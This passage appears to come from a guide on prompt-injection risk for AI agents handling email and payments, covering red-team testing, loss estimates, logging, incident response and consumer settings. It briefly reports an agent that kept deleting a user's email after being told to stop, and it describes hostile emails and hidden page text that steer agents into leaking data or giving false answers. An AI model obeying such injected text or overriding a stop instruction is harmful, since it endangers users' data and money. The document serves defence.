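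Government tests are most useful for ruling models out. In 2025, NIST reported that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running leading American models. A gap that large is probably not just a quirk of the test.

### Paid testers

People paid for successful attacks find ones that fixed test suites miss. Dziemian and colleagues' competition offered $40,000 in prizes and drew about 272,000 attempts, roughly 15 cents each before the organisers' own costs. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a firm should care more about its testers' skill than their number. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests for measuring how well defences withstand attackers who adapt. But the participants attacked models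 in prepared conversations, without any customer's permissions or approval rules in place.

Security companies also sell or publish tests. *How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026) describes how the security company Snyk runs each model as a chatbot, a coding agent, a personnel assistant and a personal assistant. An automated attacker revises its attempts against each one. In August, GPT-5.6 Terra had an overall risk score of 83 out of 1,000, where lower is better, but it scored 108 as a personal assistant, the role closest to the furniture maker's use. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could raise the measured rates, and that their test becomes less informative as newer models resist the current attacker. Snyk also has a commercial interest in the risks it measures.

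The firm still needs to test its own copy. If the furniture maker hires a tester for five days, the tester could spend the first two knowing only the office email address, then get the permission table and the confirmation policy for the other three. If attacks start to work only on the third day, the firm has been relying partly on secrecy. The contract should require a record of every attempt, including the failures.

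### Ordinary tasks and blocked tasks

An agent can look safe because it gets nothing done, as CaMeL did on AgentDyn. In a milder case from *Render Before Reading*, no attack on an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions. The researchers inspected the runs and found that the agent had often put off payments because the user's request was vague. They then told the agent that it had enough information to act, so that the test would measure resistance to attacks more than hesitation.

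For every run, a reviewer should check whether the assistant finished the user's task and whether any harm occurred. A run is a success only if the task was finished and no harm occurred.

Suppose the furniture maker's tester writes 60 attack scenarios and tries each five times. These results are invented:

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The detector removed the hostile text | 96 |
| The model ignored the hostile text and finished the task | 141 |
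| The model ignored the hostile text but left the task unfinished | 48 |
| The model obeyed, and a permission rule blocked the action | 9 |
| The model obeyed, and the manager rejected the action | 4 |
| The model obeyed, and the attack succeeded | 2 |

Attacks succeeded in 2 of 300 attempts, or 0.7%, but the model obeyed the attacker 15 times. If the firm later loosens its permission rules, some of the nine blocked actions will cause losses. The manager's four rejections are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the manager knew about the test and was paying attention. To find out how the model responds on its own, the tester can repeat the 96 attempts with the detector off.

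The 48 unfinished tasks aren't safe successes either, because they show that a stranger can stop the assistant from working by emailing it. That would be a nuisance in a quiet week and expensive just before a trade fair.

Both successful attacks came from the same scenario, in which a customer's email led the assistant to include another customer's delivery address in a reply, and the manager approved the reply.

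### What the results say about payments

The 300 attempts covered only 60 scenarios, and an attack succeeded in one of them. The true share of scenarios that an attacker could break in five tries might be as high as about 8%. If all 300 attempts had been independent and none had succeeded, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the success rate near 1%.

No attack on payments succeeded, so the manager proposes letting the assistant release payments without approval. The supplier's standard settings allow this for any account, up to €2,000 at a time. Suppose the firm keeps €60,000 in the bank and receives 200 hostile emails a year. If each has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. The expected loss is that chance multiplied by the most an attacker could take before somebody notices.

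| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 200 | Expected loss, no daily cap | Expected loss, €5,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | €52,000 | €4,300 |
| 0.1% | 18% | €10,900 | €900 |
| 0.05% | 10% | €5,700 | €480 |

Switching to a model that halves the attack success rate, from 0.1% to 0.05%, roughly halves the expected loss. The cap cuts the expected loss by more than 90%. Even at a success rate of 1%, the capped assistant has a lower expected loss than an uncapped one at 0.05%. The firm can also set and check the cap, whereas it would need thousands of test scenarios to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

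These figures are rough because real attempts are not independent and not every attacker would take the maximum. The cap column also assumes that someone spots the theft the same day. If nobody checks the account for four days, the possible loss is €20,000, so checking the bank statement daily does more to limit losses than most improvements to the model. A payment cap doesn't protect against data leaks, which the firm can limit only by giving the assistant less data.

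For a firm with twelve employees, the worst loss matters more than the average. A company with thousands of such accounts can treat an average loss of €10,900 a year as a running cost, but the furniture maker has only one account, and losing €60,000 in an afternoon might put it out of business.

### Approve, restrict, pilot or refuse

The firm doesn't have to make one decision about the whole product. It can decide separately for each ability.

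| Decision | Grounds | The furniture maker's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The ability works, the firm can afford the worst loss, and it can see and stop what the assistant does | Writing drafts and preparing payments |
| Approve with fewer abilities | One kind of access causes most of the risk, and the work is still useful without it | Replying to customers, with access to only one customer's records at a time |
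| Pilot | The worst loss is small, but nobody knows how well the assistant will handle real work | Proposing delivery dates for one van, for six weeks |
| Refuse | The possible loss outweighs the benefit, or the firm couldn't see or stop the harm | Releasing payments without approval |

The time saved by automatic payments does not justify the expected loss. The manager would save perhaps two minutes on each of ten payments a week, or about 17 hours a year. Even with the cap, the expected loss is €900 a year if 0.1% of attacks succeed and €4,300 if 1% do, and the test was far too small to show which rate is closer to the true one.

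The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies would be stricter. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out handling customers' mail or payments. But their guidance is partly for operators of critical infrastructure, and a furniture maker can reasonably accept risks that a power company shouldn't. They also advise, as TechInformed reports, beginning with low-risk work before giving an agent more autonomy, and that still suits a firm of any size.

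A pilot needs an end date and a stated result that would end it early. It is useful for measuring how often the assistant makes mistakes and how many approvals the manager has to handle. But six weeks without an incident may only mean that nobody tried an attack, so the tester should keep sending harmless test attacks during the pilot.

### Testing again after changes

An approval applies only to the configuration that the firm tested. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, the organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at installation. Other agents gradually come to rely on that agent's output, so when an attacker later breaks in, the damage is greater than the organisation would have predicted from its review.

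The furniture maker could keep a short test of 20 attacks and ten ordinary tasks, and run it after any change to a connector, a tool description, a permission or the confirmation policy. It should run the full test when the agent gets a new model or a new ability. The supplier may replace the model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice. The short test also becomes less useful if the attacks never change, so the tester should replace some of them each time.

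After the supplier fixes a weakness, the tester should also try variations of the attack that the supplier hasn't seen.

### What to log and when to suspend the assistant

Amazon Web Services (2026) warns customers about records of an agent's activity: "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." The firm should keep:

- each user's request, and the outside text the assistant processed, with its source
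- every tool call, with its details and result
- every approval, refusal and block
- the versions of the model, harness and tool descriptions in use at the time

The assistant must not be able to edit these logs. They will contain private data, so the firm should restrict who can read them and set a date for deleting them. Amazon Web Services also recommends that every account used by software have a human owner who understands the technical and business sides. In a small firm, this person is probably the office manager, with a deputy to cover holidays.

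The assistant should be suspended immediately if a payment or email goes out without a matching approval, if someone finds a forwarding rule or shared link that nobody remembers creating, or if the supplier warns that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Other events should be reviewed the same day, such as a run of blocked actions, a changed tool description, or an assistant suddenly opening far more files than usual. A blocked attempt to pay an unknown account causes no loss, but it may mean that the model obeyed an attacker and only the last safeguard worked.

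Anyone in the firm should be able to suspend the assistant without asking permission. A false alarm costs a few hours of typing.

### Responding to a suspected hijack

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but much of its advice also suits customers, including collecting evidence, shutting down the unwanted activity, verifying that it is contained before resuming, and telling the people affected.

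Its definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so it excludes actions caused by prompt injection. A supplier could therefore truthfully report no control incidents in a year when attackers hijacked dozens of its customers' assistants through prompt injection.

If the furniture maker finds an email that nobody approved, it could respond like this:

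1. **Cut off access.** Revoke the assistant's access at the bank and the mail service. If money has moved, phone the bank first.
2. **Keep the evidence.** Save the logs, the assistant's notes and any suspicious messages before anyone resets or reinstalls the product.
3. **Find out what happened.** Compare the assistant's log with the records of the bank and the mail service. Asking the assistant is a poor substitute, because the hostile text may still be in its context.
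4. **Look for more.** Search the other mailboxes for the same message, and check for false notes and for any access the assistant gave to others.
5. **Tell people.** Inform the supplier and any customers whose data has leaked. Under EU law, the firm generally has 72 hours from learning of a leak of personal data to report it to the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
6. **Fix and retest.** Recreate the attack in the test copy, along with some variations, and restore access only once the new limits stop them.

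The firm should agree with its supplier in advance on which of these jobs the supplier will do. *AI Incident Response* (2026), a framework from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, has a section on dividing the work between provider and customer. The supplier may hold the only full record of what the model processed, so the furniture maker needs to know whom to call for it outside business hours.

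## What individual users can check and do

Someone who connects an agent to a personal mailbox can't hire a security tester or negotiate a contract, but they can decide which accounts the agent can access, what it may do without asking, and how to word each request. The choice of accounts matters most because an agent can't misuse an account it can't access, even if an attacker fools it completely.

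### Four questions before connecting anything

The table shows where to find the answers in ChatGPT and in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

| Question | ChatGPT | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts can it use? | Connected accounts are under Settings > Apps or Plugins. Websites it may still be signed in to are under Settings > Cloud browser > Cookies. | Any account the Chrome profile is signed in to |
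| What can it do without asking? | The permission for each app, and the website setting under Cloud browser | The mode in the chat box menu, and the approved sites under Settings > Permissions |
| Where can I see what it did? | The conversation, then the service's own records, such as the sent folder | The permission history under Settings > Permissions, then the service's own records |
| How do I cut it off? | Disconnect the app and clear the cloud browser's cookies | Revoke its sites and sign the profile out of them |

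The signed-in accounts an agent can use may differ between two browsers from the same company. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can't use the sign-ins on the user's own device. But once the user signs in to a website in the cloud browser, the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it (OpenAI, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*). The ChatGPT desktop app also has a browser with its own sign-ins, while OpenAI's Chrome extension uses the person's existing profile, including its open tabs and signed-in accounts (OpenAI, *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*). Google's agent Gemini Spark can also use signed-in Chrome accounts and saved credentials if the user permits it (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*).

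OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* explains that a user who connects Google apps must grant every permission ChatGPT requests for them. The user can connect fewer apps, but can't untick individual permissions on Google's screen. Someone who only wants email summaries therefore has to rely on ChatGPT's own settings to stop it from making changes. Withholding the permission would be safer, because Google would then block changes even if ChatGPT's settings failed.

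### What each control prevents, and what it costs

| Control | What it prevents | What can still happen | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing while signed out | Misuse of the user's accounts on those websites | False answers, or a leak from the request or a connected app | No member prices, order history or saved addresses |
| Approving each website | Visits to sites the task doesn't need | An attack through an approved site | Interruptions |
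| Confirming or watching sensitive steps | Mistakes the user notices in time | A harmful step that looks routine | Much of the time the agent was supposed to save |
| Lockdown Mode | Many ways of sending data out | A false or manipulated answer | No agent mode, deep research or live browsing |
| "Elevated Risk" label | Nothing by itself | Any attack the feature allows | None |

Users can browse while signed out by clearing the cookies in ChatGPT's cloud browser, or by giving Claude a separate Chrome profile with no sensitive accounts, which Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends. This is worthwhile because malicious web content has tricked browsing agents with access to signed-in accounts into exposing credentials, according to research mentioned in TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9*. Some older advice refers to the logged-out mode and Watch mode in OpenAI's Atlas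 browser, which OpenAI has since retired. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, describes Watch mode as requiring the user's confirmation for sensitive actions.

By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks the user before it opens a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every website, which OpenAI advises against. In Claude's "Manually approve" mode, the user approves a plan that lists the websites Claude will use, and Claude has to ask before using any others. Approving a website doesn't make its contents trustworthy, because strangers may have written them, as with the reviews on a well-known shop's site or most of the messages in a mailbox.

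ChatGPT asks for confirmation before sensitive steps, namely sharing personal information, making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reports that Google's Auto Browse, which carries out tasks in Chrome, also asks before certain sensitive actions.

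Claude's side panel now starts in "Automatically approve" mode when it runs as a Cowork session. This mode automatically checks each action, much like auto mode in Claude Code. "Skip all approvals" turns off both the approval prompts and the automatic check, so it is a poor choice for any task that involves reading strangers' text.

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. Users can turn it on under Settings > Security. ChatGPT can then browse only cached (saved) copies of web pages, so it doesn't need to contact a website that an attacker might control. It also can't download files or show images from the web. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and changes through connected apps where these conflict with its protections.

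Lockdown Mode protects less than its name might suggest. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it doesn't affect network access in Codex or change ChatGPT's memory. The document doesn't mention dots or the cloud browser, so people who use either shouldn't assume that the mode covers them. Users can also turn it off for a single chat, which is convenient but makes it easy to remove the protection from a chat that needs it.

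OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that most people don't need Lockdown Mode, which is meant for users such as executives and security teams. That seems right for someone who mainly asks ChatGPT for recipes, but it is less obvious for someone who uploads medical letters. That person could turn the mode on only when working with the letters.

OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label marks a short list of features, such as network access for Codex, whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI removes a label when it decides the safeguards are good enough for general use. A label is a good reason to read the explanation beside it, but a feature without one can still be risky.

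### Narrow requests and open-ended ones

OpenAI advises against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A narrower request would be "List today's emails from my daughter's school and the dates they mention. Don't reply to anything or open any links."

Suppose one of the day's emails is from a stranger who asks for last year's tax return. Under the open-ended request, sending the return could seem like one of the actions needed, and the model has to guess whether the user would want it. The narrow request gives the model a much better reason not to send the return, which has nothing to do with school dates. It also gives an automatic reviewer a definite task to compare the action with. And if ChatGPT asks for approval to send an email, the user knows at once that something is wrong, because the task didn't involve sending any.

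The AutoDojo experiments with open-ended requests support the advice to give agents specific instructions. OpenAI adds that these make attacks harder but don't eliminate the risk. The wording of a request only influences the model, so the agent's permissions should be narrow too. For example, someone who asks for a list of dates has no reason to let the agent send mail unprompted.

Narrow requests take more effort because the user has to know what they want before they start, and may need five requests where one vague request would have been enough.

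### Comparing prices while signed out

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to compare the price of a particular washing machine, including delivery, at four named shops. They clear the cloud browser's cookies first and tell ChatGPT not to sign in or buy anything. A hostile page then can't place an order through their shop accounts or see their past purchases.

Users also need to check the connected apps. ChatGPT chooses whether to use a website, a connected app or both, so a browser with no sign-ins doesn't keep the agent out of a connected mailbox. For this task, users can disconnect the email app, or set it to "Always ask" and refuse any request to read the mailbox.

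The main remaining risk is a bad answer. A page might contain hidden text that makes the agent leave out a cheaper competitor or recommend a fake shop. Users should therefore open the chosen shop in their own browser, typing the address themselves, and check the price before paying. Users may miss a loyalty discount, and some shops block automated browsers. Lockdown Mode is unsuitable here because it may show a cached page with an outdated price.

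### Clearing an inbox with permission to send

Now suppose the same person has 2,000 unread emails and wants an agent to sort them, delete the junk and answer the rest. If the agent can send email, access to the mailbox alone gives it all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The mailbox also receives password-reset links for many other accounts, so the damage could extend well beyond email.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four settings for a connected app:

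- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading, which is hopeless for 2,000 emails.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but makes it ask before changing anything.
- "Allow low-risk actions" leaves ChatGPT to decide which changes are minor.
- "Allow all actions" removes the extra approval prompts, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk.

The second setting suits this job best. The user could first ask the agent to list senders whose mail looks like junk, without changing anything in the inbox. After reading the list, they could have the agent archive those messages, since an archived email is easy to recover if the agent misjudged it. For the rest, they could ask for draft replies and send the good ones themselves. Reviewing sixty drafts in one evening would risk approval fatigue, so ten at a time is more realistic.

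This is slower than telling an agent to "clear my inbox", and some people will decide it isn't worth it. But a broad instruction like that can go badly even without an attacker, as it did for the safety researcher whose agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop.

Anthropic is stricter still and strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome on work accounts with sensitive company data or on sites containing other people's personal information. Taken literally, this advice excludes almost every email account.

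### What to do after a suspicious action

Anthropic lists three warning signs: Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. An email that the user didn't write or a payment they don't recognise is more serious. If money is leaving an account, the user should phone the bank first.

1. Stop the task with the product's stop button, because an instruction in the chat depends on the agent obeying it. Closing the laptop isn't enough for ChatGPT's cloud browser, which keeps working after the user's own device is off.
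2. Revoke the agent's access. In ChatGPT, this means disconnecting the account, since a stricter permission leaves it connected. Clear the cloud browser's cookies, then remove the agent in the mail provider's own settings as well.
3. Change passwords from a browser the agent can't use, beginning with the email account, and sign out all other sessions. ChatGPT's secure sign-in form keeps passwords from the model, but the agent may have read others in old emails or files. For the ChatGPT account itself, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe a list of active sessions under Settings > Security, where eligible users can sign out any they don't recognise.
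4. Check the sent and deleted mail, forwarding rules, shared files, recent orders and card payments. The agent's own account of what it did is not good evidence.
5. Save screenshots of the conversation, then report the incident to the developer. Claude has a feedback option in the chat, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index has a page on unrecognised account activity. Warn anyone who received a message the user didn't intend to send.
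6. Look through the agent's saved memories and files before reconnecting anything. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT doesn't delete them, so a false note could influence later tasks.

### What users cannot judge for themselves

A web page can contain text that users can't see. An attack may also succeed without showing any of Anthropic's warning signs, as in the competition where attackers had to keep the agent's final answer looking normal.

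Published figures don't help an individual much either. Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that less than 0.08% of attacks succeed in its internal testing with Claude Opus 4.8. At exactly 0.08%, a user who faced 50 independent attacks in a year would have about a 4% chance of at least one succeeding. But users can't know whether to expect 50 attacks or none, and the test used techniques Anthropic already knew about. In one of the company's coding tests, with a stronger attacker and no probes, attacks on the same model succeeded nearly 90% of the time.

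Users can find it hard to establish even what an agent is allowed to do. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions Claude may never take, whatever the user permits. The company's safety page has a shorter list of prohibited actions that omits ordinary purchases, and it says users remain responsible for any purchases Claude makes. A user who reads both pages still won't know whether Claude can buy something.

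Critics argue that safety shouldn't depend on users' vigilance. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune in 2025 that it was reasonable to doubt whether the trade-off made sense for everyday users until these systems had much clearer boundaries. The campaign group Privacy International has urged the industry to make security a core design principle and give people adequate controls. Its *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* questions OpenAI's assurance that "you're always in control" of an earlier agent. OpenAI used the same phrase as a heading in *Introducing dots* in September 2026.

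OpenAI argues that users should make some of these choices themselves, especially when their own private data is involved, because people differ in how much risk they will accept. That is reasonable for someone who understands the risk, but few people can estimate the chance that an email will hijack their agent. The critics have the better argument about defaults, because a developer can test thousands of attacks and set cautious limits for everybody. Users are better placed to judge whether a reply says what they meant, or whether they want what the agent is about to buy.
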